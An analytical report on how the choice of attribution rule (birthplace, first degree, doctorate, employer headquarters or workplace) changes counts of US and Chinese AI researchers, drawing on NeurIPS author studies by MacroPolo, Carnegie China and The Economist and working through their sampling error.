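# How the Choice of Country for Each Researcher Changes Measures of National AI Talent

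## What it means to assign a researcher to a country

Measures of national AI talent are counts of artificial intelligence researchers by country. Governments, think tanks and journalists use them to judge which country leads the field, usually by comparing the United States and China. Such a count needs a list of researchers and a rule for assigning each one to a country. The rule can matter as much as the list because AI researchers move. Someone may earn a first degree in one country and a doctorate in another, then join a company headquartered in a third.

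*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026 by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's Carnegie China, covers people with papers at the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of these researchers, 57 percent took their first degree in China and 13 percent in the United States, while 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. China's lead is therefore 44 percentage points if researchers are assigned to the country of their first degree, and 7 points if they are assigned to the country where they work.

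For the 2022 conference, the country ranked first depended on whether authors were assigned by first degree or by place of work. China led by first degree, with 46 percent of the authors, and the United States led by place of work, with 46 percent to China's 27 percent.

### What a publication record contains

Counting researchers through their papers is a form of bibliometrics, the application of statistics to publication records. *A Bibliometric Approach to Tracking International Scientific Migration* (Moed and Halevi, 2012) represents each researcher by an author number in a database and treats a researcher as active in a given year if they published an article that year. It counts a change over time in the country of the author's affiliation, the institution the author names on a paper, as a move from one country to another.

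When a model assigns researchers to countries by affiliation, the country is where the author worked while doing the research, not the author's nationality, birthplace or official residence. Any move before the first publication is therefore missed. Suppose one student leaves China after a bachelor's degree and another after a master's, and both first publish as doctoral students in Ohio. Their publication records look the same, and both careers seem to begin in the United States. To find out where they came from, an analyst needs a CV or a similar source.

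OpenReview profiles are a convenient substitute for the CVs of NeurIPS authors. The conference takes submissions through the OpenReview website, where researchers enter their own career histories, as Stan (2026) explained in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. According to OpenReview's help page, *Entering Institutional Data*, each entry requires a position, a start date, and the institution's web domain, name and country, but not the researcher's birthplace. One entry is enough to save a profile, so a first degree may be missing.

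NeurIPS (2025) reported 21,575 submissions and 5,290 acceptances for 2025, or about one in four. This selectivity is the usual reason for treating NeurIPS authors as an elite. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) used a 25.6 percent acceptance rate to classify them as roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China has continued the series. However, an acceptance rate describes papers, and using it to rank researchers requires an assumption. The 2025 authors are the latest complete set, since the next conference opens on December 6, 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026).

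Readers of these counts often want to know who will build the next frontier model, meaning an AI model among the most capable at the time of its release. Because capability is hard to rank, the research organisation Epoch AI defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, when they were released. The people who build these models may or may not publish at NeurIPS.

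### Five attribution rules

An attribution rule determines how a study assigns a researcher, paper or model to a country. There are five main rules for researchers, and each suits a different question.

Assigning researchers by birthplace credits the country that raised them. Papers don't list authors' birthplaces, so analysts infer them. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) used the location of a researcher's high school where it could be found, and otherwise the location of their undergraduate university. It acknowledged that this method counted a person born in China as born in the United States if they went to college there and their high school could not be traced. *Voices of Innovation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used a looser category, grouping together leading AI researchers in the United States who were foreign-born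 or foreign-educated. The largest contingents came from China, with 50 researchers, and India, with 14.

Assigning researchers by first degree credits the country where they studied as undergraduates. This rule produces the 57 and 13 percent, and the Talent Tracker has used it from the start. Ma and Yang call a person with a Chinese undergraduate degree "Chinese-origin", but Carnegie Endowment (2025) more cautiously described the undergraduate degree as "a rough proxy for country of origin". The terms "China-educated" and "US-educated" are plainer, and mean that the person holds a first degree from a university in that country. Neither term indicates where the person was born or what passport they hold.

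The doctorate rule assigns researchers to the country that trained them to do research. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) uses this rule. It covers people who earned science and engineering doctorates at US universities between 1980 and 2019, and uses their later publications to track where they went. If a researcher earns a first degree in China and a doctorate in California, then returns to China, the United States has lost a scientist under the doctorate rule, but China has kept one under the first-degree rule.

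The last two rules both concern a researcher's current job, and people often confuse them. The headquarters rule assigns a researcher to the country where the employer has its head office, while the location rule uses the country where the researcher physically works. The two rules agree for most university staff but can differ for employees of multinational companies. MacroPolo's 2019 analysts used the headquarters rule and noted that it counted a Chinese-born researcher at Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing, as affiliated with an American institution.

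A single publication may use both headquarters and physical location to assign researchers to countries. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), which covers authors from the 2019 conference, reported that American institutions employed nearly 60 percent of top-tier researchers, compared with 10.6 percent for China. Its chart of the origins of researchers at US institutions defines those institutions by headquarters, while its chart of where China-educated researchers now live uses physical location. Notes beneath the charts give the definitions, but readers who see a figure quoted in the press do not see the note.

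### Ten invented researchers

A made-up sample of ten researchers shows how much the choice of rule alone can change national counts. Researchers 1 and 2 have spent their whole lives and careers in China. Researcher 3 has too, apart from a doctorate in the United States. Researchers 4 and 5 were born and first educated in China and have been in the United States ever since. Researcher 6 has never left China but works in the Beijing laboratory of an American company. Researcher 7 was born in China but has studied and worked only in the United States. Researcher 8 was born in the United States and has always studied and worked there. Researcher 9 was born and first educated in India, then moved to the United States. Researcher 10 has never left Britain but works in the London laboratory of an American company.

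| Researcher | Birthplace | First degree | Doctorate | Employer's headquarters | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | China | China | China | China | China |
| 2 | China | China | China | China | China |
| 3 | China | China | US | China | China |
| 4 | China | China | US | US | US |
| 5 | China | China | US | US | US |
| 6 | China | China | China | US | China |
| 7 | China | US | US | US | US |
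| 8 | US | US | US | US | US |
| 9 | India | India | US | US | US |
| 10 | UK | UK | UK | US | UK |
| **China's share** | 70% | 60% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| **US share** | 10% | 20% | 60% | 70% | 50% |

The table counts the same researchers in both columns. China leads by 60 points when they are assigned to countries by birthplace, and the United States leads by 40 points when they are assigned by headquarters.

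When researchers are assigned by first degree instead of birthplace, only no. 7 changes country, and China's lead falls from 60 points to 40. When they are assigned by workplace instead of their employer's headquarters, only nos. 6 and 10 change, and the American lead falls from 40 points to 10. No. 6 accounts for 20 of those 30 points, because moving one person from the American column to the Chinese one takes a tenth of the sample from one side and adds it to the other. No. 10 moves to Britain and so accounts for only 10. In general, in a sample of *n* people, reassigning one person between the two countries being compared shifts the gap by 2/*n*, while reassigning one to or from a third country shifts it by 1/*n*. In a comparison of the United States and China, reassigning an employee of an American laboratory in Beijing from headquarters to workplace therefore shifts the gap twice as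 much as reassigning one in a third country.

Two real researchers with careers like the invented ones appear in 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on an article by Ma in the *Washington Post*. Kaiming He studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a doctorate in Hong Kong, and joined Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. There he and his co-authors wrote the paper on deep residual learning, a method for training very deep neural networks, which by *Nature*'s count is the most cited study of this century. He was then close to no. 6, and the paper is Chinese by location and American by headquarters. He now has tenure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a second post at Google DeepMind, so he counts as American under both rules, though his first degree is Chinese. Fei-Fei Li, who grew up in Sichuan and studied at Princeton, is closer to no. 7.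 She counts as Chinese in a study that classifies researchers by where they grew up, but as American in one that uses their university.

According to MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, most of the top AI researchers in Europe who work outside universities are employed by American companies, at places such as Google DeepMind in London. Assigning researchers to the country where their employer is headquartered leaves all of these people out of Europe's total.

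Claims about brain drain depend even more on the choice of rule, because they need two: one for who belongs to a country and another for who is there now. China's retention rate, the share of its researchers who have stayed, could therefore be reported as several different figures. Counting by physical location, four of the seven researchers born in China work there (57 percent), as do four of the six who are China-educated (67 percent) and all three with Chinese doctorates. If the analyst keeps the China-educated group but counts by employer headquarters instead, the figure drops to 50 percent.

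### Matching the rule to the question

The best rule depends on the purpose. An education ministry that wants to know whether its universities produce good researchers should look at where researchers earned their first degrees, and perhaps their doctorates. The location of the employer's headquarters is more useful for judging which companies have the staff to build a frontier model, since a firm can have employees in London and Beijing work on the same project. The workplace matters most for determining whom a government can tax, hire or stop at the border.

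Sometimes none of the five fits. MacroPolo's 2020 report estimated what would happen if the United States cancelled the visas and immigration status of every researcher of Chinese origin. America would lose 29 percent of its top-tier AI researchers, and China's number would more than double. The calculation based origin on the country of a researcher's first degree and assumed that everyone affected would return there. But immigration law applies according to citizenship, which no column in the table records. No. 4 may have become an American citizen, in which case they would be unaffected. No. 7 may still hold a Chinese passport, but the first-degree rule would leave them out. The estimate gives a useful rough size but not an exact headcount.

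Nearly every paper lists its authors' affiliations, but finding a researcher's first degree takes a CV, and finding their birthplace may mean asking them. Analysts therefore tend to use the rule that is easiest to apply, then describe the result as if they had used the rule they wanted. A common example is calling researchers "Chinese-born" when the only evidence is their undergraduate university.

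An analyst who has to produce a figure, or judge someone else's, has these steps to work through:

1. Choose the population. Had the ten people come from the staff lists of American companies, nos. 1, 2 and 3 would be missing and every share in the table would change.
2. Assign each person a country of origin, which includes deciding what evidence is good enough to call no. 7 Chinese.
3. Assign a country of work, and divide the credit when one paper has authors in several countries.
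4. Trace careers through publication records, where a database can fuse two people with the same name into one author.
5. Measure who stays and who leaves, after fixing the group, the date and what counts as staying.
6. Test the chosen rule against the people who actually build frontier models.
7. Follow the figure into forecasts and policy arguments, and check whether the rule behind it suits the claim it now supports.
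8. Decide how much a count of researchers can say about a country's strength in AI at all.

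## Choosing which researchers to count

Analysts take their researchers from three lists: everyone who publishes on AI, the authors at a selective conference, and the people a company names as contributors to a model. The choice of list can favour one country before the analyst applies any rule for assigning researchers to countries.

### All AI authors, conference authors and model contributors

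Digital Science, a research technology company, counts active AI researchers using its publications database, Dimensions. Its chief executive, Daniel Hook, analysed AI publications from 2000 to 2024 and found 30,000 active researchers in China (Ellis, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, 2025). The company's more recent figures are 51,000 for China and 14,000 for the United States, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that, by Digital Science's count, China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

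Another count of much the same population puts the United States ahead. An office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and the data company Dongbi found more than 63,000 researchers in the United States and about 52,000 in China, based on what they considered high-quality AI publications from 2015 to 2024, according to TMTPOST's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025). The two counts have nearly the same total for China, but their totals for the United States differ by a factor of 4.5.

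The definition of an active researcher may explain part of this. A ten-year window can include someone who published in 2016 and then went to work on products, while a count of active researchers would drop them. The definition of an AI paper matters too. A fixed list of keywords misses new subfields and favours computer science journals. Topic labels, such as those in the open publications database OpenAlex, cover more papers and can bring in a radiologist who uses a neural network to read scans. Digital Science's figure for China rose by 70 percent between July 2025 and November 2026, which is more likely to reflect a change in definition or in the database's coverage than hiring alone.

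A broad count gives the author of one applied paper the same weight as the inventor of a training method. It also leaves out engineers who build AI systems without writing papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts developers as well as researchers, and reports that the number of them moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since the 2010s. Yet 2,300 of the NeurIPS 2025 authors in Carnegie China's sample worked in the United States after a first degree elsewhere, according to Herald Economy's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026). Both can be true because people who moved years ago still work in American laboratories after new arrivals slow down.

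Contributor lists come closest to identifying the people who build frontier models, but each covers a single company, which decides whom to name, and they leave out almost everyone at universities. 凤凰网 reports that, by *The Economist*'s count, 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 hold at least one degree from a Chinese university. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes the team behind the Chinese model DeepSeek as educated entirely in China.

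Conference authors fall between these two extremes. Their work has been judged by reviewers, and there are enough of them to compare countries. But a NeurIPS list leaves out people who publish only at other conferences, and it includes students who helped with a single accepted paper. MacroPolo acknowledged in 2019 that NeurIPS was just one conference, though especially important for deep learning, and that a fuller picture would also need citation counts and other conferences.

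The ranking also depends on how selective the list is. MacroPolo separated the top 2 percent of researchers from the top 20 percent. In 2022, China-educated researchers made up 47 percent of the larger group but 26 percent of the smaller one, just behind the 28 percent educated in the United States, according to MIT Technology Review (2024). With the same conference and the same first-degree rule, either country could therefore rank first, depending on the cutoff.

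### The NeurIPS studies

MacroPolo's first study covered the 2018 conference and used a small sample of authors with Chinese surnames to estimate how many of the 3,824 authors were Chinese-born. For 2019, it instead sampled 675 authors of all backgrounds and recorded where each had earned a first degree, attended graduate school and found work. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, returned to this sample and reported its shares by country. MacroPolo then repeated the study for 2022. That year's sample appears to have had about 3,150 authors, since Herald Economy reports that the 1,460 with Chinese first degrees made up 46.3 percent.

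Two studies cover the 2025 conference. Carnegie China started with all 25,677 authors and kept the 10,280 whose undergraduate and graduate careers were both known. Stan reported that AI tools processed the authors' OpenReview career histories and people checked the results. *The Economist* used 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors.

The table gives the shares from all of these studies in percent. A dash marks a missing figure.

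| Conference | Study | Authors in sample | First degree in China | First degree in US | Work in China | Work in US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 675 | 29 | 20 | 11 | 59 |
| 2022 | MacroPolo, as first published | – | 47 | – | 28 | 42 |
| 2022 | Carnegie Endowment, as now given | about 3,150 | 46 | 20 | 27 | 46 |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 57 | 13 | 41 | 34 |
| 2025 | *The Economist* | almost 4,000 | 51 | – | 37 | 32 |

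NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, and Carnegie China counted 5,823 in 2025. Multiplying each country's workplace share by the number of papers gives a crude measure of its output. By this measure, American output more than doubled, from about 840 papers to about 2,000, even though the American share fell by 25 percentage points. Chinese output rose from about 160 papers to about 2,400.

Growth also makes it harder to say who belongs to the elite. MacroPolo counted 2,671 papers for 2022, but the conference's fact sheet, NeurIPS (2022), lists 2,905. The sheet gives an acceptance rate of 20 percent, although 2,905 of the 9,634 submissions it reports would be 30 percent. MacroPolo's rate was 25.6 percent, so "top 20 percent" is a loose label.

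The difference in paper counts probably comes from the conference's smaller tracks, such as the one for datasets and benchmarks. Carnegie China's total for 2025 is 533 higher than the 5,290 acceptances the conference announced, which suggests that Carnegie China counted these tracks in 2025 and MacroPolo did not in 2022. The extra papers should have little effect on national shares. They are 9 percent of the 2025 total, so even if China's share of their authors were 10 percentage points higher than in the other papers, its overall share would rise by less than one point.

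### Why two studies of the same conference disagree

For 2025, *The Economist* reports that 51 percent of authors have a Chinese first degree, while Carnegie China reports 57.4 percent. Sampling error is one possible reason for the difference. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95 percent margin of error on a share *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a share of 51 percent in a sample of 4,000 authors, the margin is plus or minus 1.5 points.

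But *The Economist* sampled whole papers, and if one author of a paper took a first degree in China, the others are more likely to have done so too. A sample of 4,000 co-authors therefore gives less information than 4,000 researchers picked independently. The standard correction multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of sampled authors per paper and *ρ* is the correlation between co-authors' origins. *ρ* is 0 if co-authors are no more alike than researchers on different papers, and 1 if everyone on each paper has the same origin.

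With 4,000 authors on 600 papers, *m* is about 6.7. Nobody has published *ρ* for this sample, so 0.5 is a fairly cautious assumption. It gives a design effect of 3.8, and multiplying the margin by the square root of 3.8 raises it to 3.0 points. Even if *ρ* were 1, the margin would be only 4.0 points. Voxel51's *NeurIPS 2023 and the State of AI Research* gives a 2023 average of 4.98 authors per paper, which would make the margin 2.7 points with *ρ* at 0.5.

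Carnegie China's figure also has sampling error. If its 10,280 authors were a random sample with the same design effect, its margin of error would be 1.9 points. Combining that with *The Economist*'s 3.0 points gives a margin of about 3.6 points for the difference between the two studies. The actual difference is 6.4 points, so chance probably does not explain it.

Chance could explain the difference in workplace shares, though. *The Economist* puts 37 percent of researchers in China and Carnegie China puts 40.6 percent there, a gap about the size of the combined margin of error. Both find that China leads, but its lead in *The Economist*'s sample is only 5 points. The margin on a lead is wider than the margin on either share, because moving one researcher from one country to the other changes the lead by two. With the same correction, that margin is also about 5 points, so the two countries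 might be level on this sample alone. China's lead in Carnegie China's sample is 6.4 points with a margin of about 3.3, so chance would be unlikely to explain it if the sample were random.

Carnegie China counted only authors whose careers it could trace, so its sample was not random. It left out the other 15,397, or 60 percent. If none of them had a Chinese first degree, the share for the whole conference would be 23 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 83 percent. Neither extreme is believable, but a much smaller difference between traced and untraced authors would close the gap with *The Economist*. If 47 percent of the untraced authors had a Chinese first degree, compared with 57 percent of the traced ones, the share for the whole conference would be 51 percent.

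A difference of that size is plausible. Doctoral students often have short, complete career histories, while a senior researcher may list only recent jobs. Ellis quotes Hook describing China's AI workforce as young, so China may be overrepresented among the authors who are easiest to trace. This is a guess about who fills in their profile, and looking up a few hundred of the untraced authors by hand could test it.

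In the 2018 study, missing records may have had the opposite effect. MacroPolo excluded some authors with Chinese surnames who worked at Chinese institutions because it had no information on their undergraduate education. Most of them had probably studied in China, so leaving them out would tend to lower China's share. MacroPolo thought the exclusions might instead raise it, partly offsetting the study's undercount of Chinese-born researchers who had gone to college in the United States. If missing records lowered China's share then and raise it now, they account for part of its apparent rise from 29 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2025, but the rise is too large for them to explain all of it.

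*The Economist* may also have had missing records, and how it handled them would affect the share it reported. Suppose a study looks up 100 authors, finds that 51 have a Chinese first degree, and finds no education records for 11 others. The Chinese share is 51 percent of all 100 authors, but 57 percent of the 89 with known degrees. Missing records for 11 percent of authors would be enough to produce the whole gap between the two studies, with no disagreement about any individual researcher. Anyone who publishes a share should therefore say how many people had no record and whether the denominator includes them.

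The two samples may also weight people differently. Someone with five papers at the conference is about five times as likely to appear in a small sample of papers as someone with one, but a search of author profiles counts each person once. If prolific authors are less likely to have studied in China, a sample of papers will give a lower Chinese share.

Errors by the AI tools that processed the career histories matter mainly if they run in one direction, because errors that ran equally in both directions would mostly cancel out. If the tools wrongly recorded an American first degree as a Chinese one for 1 percent of the sample, or about 100 people, China's share would be 1 percentage point too high and its lead over the United States 2 points too high.

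Chance is a much bigger problem for smaller countries. MacroPolo warned that the 2022 study had fewer than 35 researchers in the whole Middle East. In a group of 35, a share of one half has a margin of error of 17 points, even before any correction for co-authors. MacroPolo also reported that Singapore had lost 65 percent of its top-tier talent since 2019. In the 2025 study, the National University of Singapore ranks 13th among all institutions and Nanyang Technological University 16th. Singapore may have fallen and recovered that quickly, but a small sample could produce a similar pattern by chance.

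### The two versions of 2022

In December 2025 Sheehan and Zhuang, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, gave the originally published 2022 workplace shares of 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China. Nine months later their colleagues Ma and Yang gave 46 and 27 percent for the same conference. Rounding can't explain the difference, because The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports the new figures as 46.4 and 27.1 percent. Ma and Yang use the new figures in their summary of findings without mentioning the old ones, and the reason for the change is unclear.

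Dropping authors with incomplete records would not by itself explain the change in shares. If those authors were spread evenly across countries, removing them would raise every country's share in proportion. When the United States' share rose from 42 to 46 percent, China's would have risen from 28 to about 31 percent, but it fell.

A switch from the location rule to the headquarters rule would help explain the increase in the American share, because the United States would gain the staff of American laboratories in Europe and Beijing. Data on where the researchers studied offer some support for this explanation. MacroPolo reported that people with American or Chinese first degrees made up 75 percent of top-tier researchers at US institutions in 2022. In the revised data, China-educated researchers working in the United States are 14.7 percent of the whole sample, and US-educated researchers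 are 19.8 percent wherever they work. If a tenth of the US-educated group had gone abroad, as in 2019, the two groups would make up about 70 percent of researchers in the United States. Most of the increase in the American share would then come from people educated outside the United States and China, as it would if the American total now included the European staff of American companies.

This is only circumstantial evidence. A new sample, or a different way of treating authors with two employers, could have had a similar effect. If MacroPolo's sample consisted of whole papers with about 4.7 authors each (the 2022 average), the margin of error on the American share would be about 3 percentage points, and two separate samples could easily differ by 4.

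In the original figures, the United States led by 14 points in 2022 and trailed by 7 in 2025, a swing of 21 points. The revision increases the swing to 26 points. Both versions show the United States losing its lead, but the revised figures show a faster change, so projections of the trend will depend on which version is used.

### How publishing habits affect the trend

These studies count only researchers who have published, and the incentives to publish differ between countries. The China Computer Federation, a professional body, puts NeurIPS in the top class of its recommended conferences, and many Chinese universities use this list in decisions about promotion. A young lecturer in China can have a strong reason to submit to NeurIPS even when the work would suit a journal better. American universities value NeurIPS papers too, but many of the leading American researchers work for companies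 that have become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size, its training data and the amount of computing power used to train it.

The number of NeurIPS authors in a country equals the number of researchers there multiplied by the share of them who get a paper accepted that year. If Chinese researchers always published at twice the American rate, author counts would overstate China's workforce relative to America's in every study, but changes in the ratio of authors would still show how the relative size of the two workforces had changed. The trend becomes misleading when one country's publication rate changes relative to the other's, for example when American companies start keeping more of their work secret.

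In Carnegie China's data, there were 1.71 authors working in the United States for every one in China in 2022, and 0.84 in 2025. If neither workforce had changed, the American publication rate would have had to fall by about half relative to the Chinese one to produce this shift. Secrecy alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall, especially as university researchers still publish.

Some of the change in the ranking of institutions looks like companies publishing less. Google ranked first in 2022, with Microsoft and Meta also in the top ten. In 2025 Google was seventh and the other two had dropped out of the top ten, according to Herald Economy. All three companies were spending far more on AI by then, so their lower rankings can't mean they had left the field. But universities in China and South Korea were also producing more papers, which would push companies down the ranking even if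 they published as much as before.

The timing of the change is a stronger argument against secrecy as its main cause. The ratio of authors in the United States to authors in China was more than 5 to 1 in 2019 and 1.5 to 1 in 2022 on the figures first published, so most of the relative change happened before OpenAI released its GPT-4 report. Chinese promotion rules may have contributed to this earlier change if they became more demanding in those years, but the NeurIPS studies have no data on that. China already led in first degrees in 2019, when 29 percent of authors had studied there as undergraduates, compared with 20 percent in the United States.

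China's recent lead by workplace is easier to erase. In Carnegie China's sample, 4,174 people worked in China and 3,514 in the United States, a difference of 660, or about 1,650 when scaled up to all the authors at the conference. The two countries would be level if the leading American companies employed about 1,650 more researchers of NeurIPS standard who no longer publish than Chinese companies did. That is possible, given how many researchers these companies employ, but nobody can count those who no longer publish from a conference programme.

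Adding these missing researchers would change the comparison by first degree much less than the comparison by workplace, partly because many of them studied in China. About 36 percent of the people in the sample who work in the United States have a Chinese first degree. If 2,000 more people with the same mix of first degrees were added to this group, the United States would then lead by workplace, with 45 percent to China's 34 percent, but the share of all researchers with a Chinese first degree would fall only from 57 to 54 percent.

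## Assigning a country of origin

More NeurIPS authors earned their first degree in China than in any other country, and the gap is large enough that China would still lead after most changes to the list of researchers. Analysts also judge where someone comes from by birthplace, citizenship, surname, secondary school, doctorate, and the affiliation on their first paper. Some of these are much easier to find than others, and each puts different people under the wrong country.

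### Birthplace and citizenship

Papers don't record where researchers were born or which passports they hold, though most readers probably take "Chinese researcher" to mean someone who was born in China or holds a Chinese passport. Biographies and interviews give the birthplaces of famous researchers, and occasionally a document reveals them for a whole team. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reported that, according to a memo, seven of the first 11 researchers Meta named to its superintelligence laboratory were born in China. 凤凰网 cites a leaked list on which half of the laboratory's original members came from China, but does not say whether this refers to birth, education or citizenship.

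Even a correct birthplace can mislead. Someone who left Shanghai at age two counts as Chinese, even if they were educated entirely in the United States.

Governments hold citizenship records but mostly publish totals. The most useful American source is the Survey of Earned Doctorates, an annual census of people completing doctorates at US universities. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* uses it to show that foreign nationals made up about 25 percent of science and engineering graduates in 1980 and have made up 40 to 45 percent since the early 1990s. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens earn nearly half of AI-relevant doctorates in the United States. The survey omits everyone who trained elsewhere, and its published totals don't show which graduates wrote which papers.

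Citizenship can also change during a career. CSET reports that about 74 percent of foreign-born graduates of top American AI doctoral programmes planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship when eligible. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese researcher who becomes American stops being a Chinese citizen. A count by citizenship could therefore show fewer Chinese researchers in America even if everyone stayed in the same job.

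Press reports often treat the country where a researcher earned a first degree as the researcher's nationality. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* reported that researchers "originally from China" made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers working in the United States and Americans 37 percent, but the underlying data record where researchers earned their first degrees. If 2 percent of the China-educated group had become American citizens, counting them as American would put Americans ahead. Counting any Chinese citizens in the US-educated group as Chinese would widen China's lead.

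MacroPolo made a similar substitution in 2020, when it described the 53 percent of researchers working outside the country of their first degree as "immigrants or foreign nationals". That group includes an American who earned a first degree at Oxford and then came home, but not a Chinese citizen who has studied and worked only in the United States.

### The 2018 surname estimate

In its study of the 2018 conference, MacroPolo used surnames, which appear on every paper, to avoid looking up thousands of careers. Its analysts checked all 113 authors whose papers were among the few chosen for oral presentation and found that 10 were Chinese-born. For the full conference, which had 3,824 authors, they picked out the 1,087 with Chinese surnames, drew a random sample of 69, and researched each person's origin, graduate school and employer. They then applied the sample's Chinese-born share to all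 1,087.

The result was 955 Chinese-born authors, which is 88 percent of the surname group and 25 percent of the conference. No whole number of people out of 69 produces 955, since 60 would give 945 and 61 would give 961. But 58 out of 66 does, so MacroPolo may have left three people unclassified. These could be some of the authors it excluded because it had no record of their undergraduate education. If all three were Chinese-born, the estimate would rise to 961, adding less than 0.2 percentage points to the Chinese-born share of the conference.

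MacroPolo gave a margin of 7.8 points at 95 percent confidence. It is easy to attach this to the wrong number. Applied to the headline 25 percent, it would suggest a range from 17 to 33 percent, but the margin belongs to the 88 percent:

- At the low end, 80.1 percent of 1,087 is about 870 people, or 23 percent of all authors.
- At the high end, 95.7 percent of 1,087 is about 1,040 people, or 27 percent of all authors.

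The range narrows from 7.8 to 2.2 points because only the surname group, which is 28 percent of the conference, went through the sampling (7.8 × 0.28 = 2.2).

This margin covers only sampling error. The estimate also assumes that none of the other 2,737 authors was born in China, but MacroPolo did not sample them to check. Some may have been, because some Chinese citizens have Uyghur, Tibetan or Mongolian names and some researchers publish under a spouse's surname. If 1 percent of them were born in China, the estimate would rise by 27 people, or 0.7 percentage points.

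The hand check dealt with the opposite error of counting everyone with a Chinese surname as Chinese. This would have given 28 percent instead of 25, because the group includes people whose families settled in Singapore or California generations ago. Some spellings, such as Lee, are also common in Korea and in English-speaking countries.

Surnames worked fairly well here because the question was about one country with distinctive names. They would be useless for finding the American share, because an author called Smith might be American, British or Australian, and many Americans have Chinese or Indian surnames. To rank countries, an analyst therefore has to look up people of every background.

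### Secondary school and first degree

MacroPolo's 2018 estimate based each researcher's country of origin on where they attended secondary school, with the country of their first degree as a fallback. Secondary school location is usually a good guide to birthplace. Earlier CSET research found a high correlation between being born abroad and attending secondary school abroad.

Academic CVs usually begin with the first degree, so earlier schooling is easiest to find for researchers with prizes or press profiles. 凤凰网 reports, for example, that Kaiming He won a first prize in a national physics competition and so gained direct admission to Tsinghua. Some researchers went to school in two countries. Fei-Fei Li moved from Sichuan to New Jersey as a teenager, so an analyst has to decide which school counts.

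Using secondary school only where it is known can assign different countries to researchers with the same background. Suppose two researchers went to the same secondary school in Chengdu and took first degrees at Princeton, but only one mentions the school on a personal website. Under MacroPolo's 2018 method, that researcher counts as Chinese and the other as American. China's share would rise if more people listed their schools, even if everyone's careers were the same.

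From the 2019 edition onwards, MacroPolo used only the first degree. Its 2020 article gives no reason for the change, but the new design suggests a possible reason. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, the 2019 study randomly selected 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers and looked up all 675 of their authors on LinkedIn and on personal or academic websites. These sources usually list universities, whatever country the person comes from. MacroPolo also wanted to trace the path from study to work, and a first degree is a natural starting point. Carnegie Endowment kept the same method for the 2025 conference so that the editions would be comparable.

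Dropping secondary school from the definition makes the 2018 figure a poor starting point for a trend. The new definition assigns people like the Princeton graduate from Chengdu to the United States, which lowers China's share. It also assigns to China anyone who went to school elsewhere and then took a first degree in China, but there are probably fewer of them. China's share rose from 25 percent in 2018 to 29 percent in 2019, and it would probably have risen more under the old definition.

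Chance could still account for the whole increase. The 2019 sample consisted of whole papers, so its margin of error must be corrected for the similarity of co-authors. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between co-authors, as before, the margin on the 29 percent is about 5.3 points. Combined with the 2.2-point margin for 2018, this gives a margin of about 5.8 points on the difference between the two years, which is larger than the 4-point increase.

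Assigning researchers to the country of their first degree misplaces those who earned it abroad, as no. 7 did in the invented sample. A Malaysian who took a first degree at the National University of Singapore counts as Singaporean, and an Indian who took one in London counts as British. Countries that recruit many foreign undergraduates therefore look like larger sources of talent than they are.

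The error in comparing China with the United States depends on how many US-educated researchers grew up in China. In the 2025 sample, about 1,340 of the 10,280 authors, or 13 percent, were educated in the United States. Nobody has published the share of them who came from China. If it were a fifth, about 270 people would be counted under China instead of the United States, raising China's share from 57 to 60 percent and lowering the American share from 13 to about 10 percent. The American total would fall by a fifth, a much larger relative change than China's.

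### CSET's test: born or educated abroad

CSET's *Voices of Innovation* instead accepts several kinds of evidence. It covers 217 leading AI researchers with US affiliations between 2010 and 2021. CSET combined three lists of 100 people, one ranked by number of AI papers, one by citations to those papers, and one by h-index, which is the largest number *h* for which someone has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Analysts then read LinkedIn profiles, CVs, official biographies, Wikipedia pages and press articles on each person.

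They classified a researcher as "foreign-born or foreign-educated" if they found evidence that the person was born, attended high school or earned any university degree outside the United States. They left ambiguous cases out of the category, so their result of 152 out of 217 researchers, or 70 percent, is a minimum. The three lists gave similar results of 71, 69 and 77 percent.

In principle, this definition could include an American who went abroad only for a doctorate, but that seems not to have happened. According to a note in the report, fewer than six people qualified by being born abroad without being educated there, and the rest had at least an undergraduate degree from another country. Counting only people with a foreign first degree would therefore have found at least 147 people, or 68 percent.

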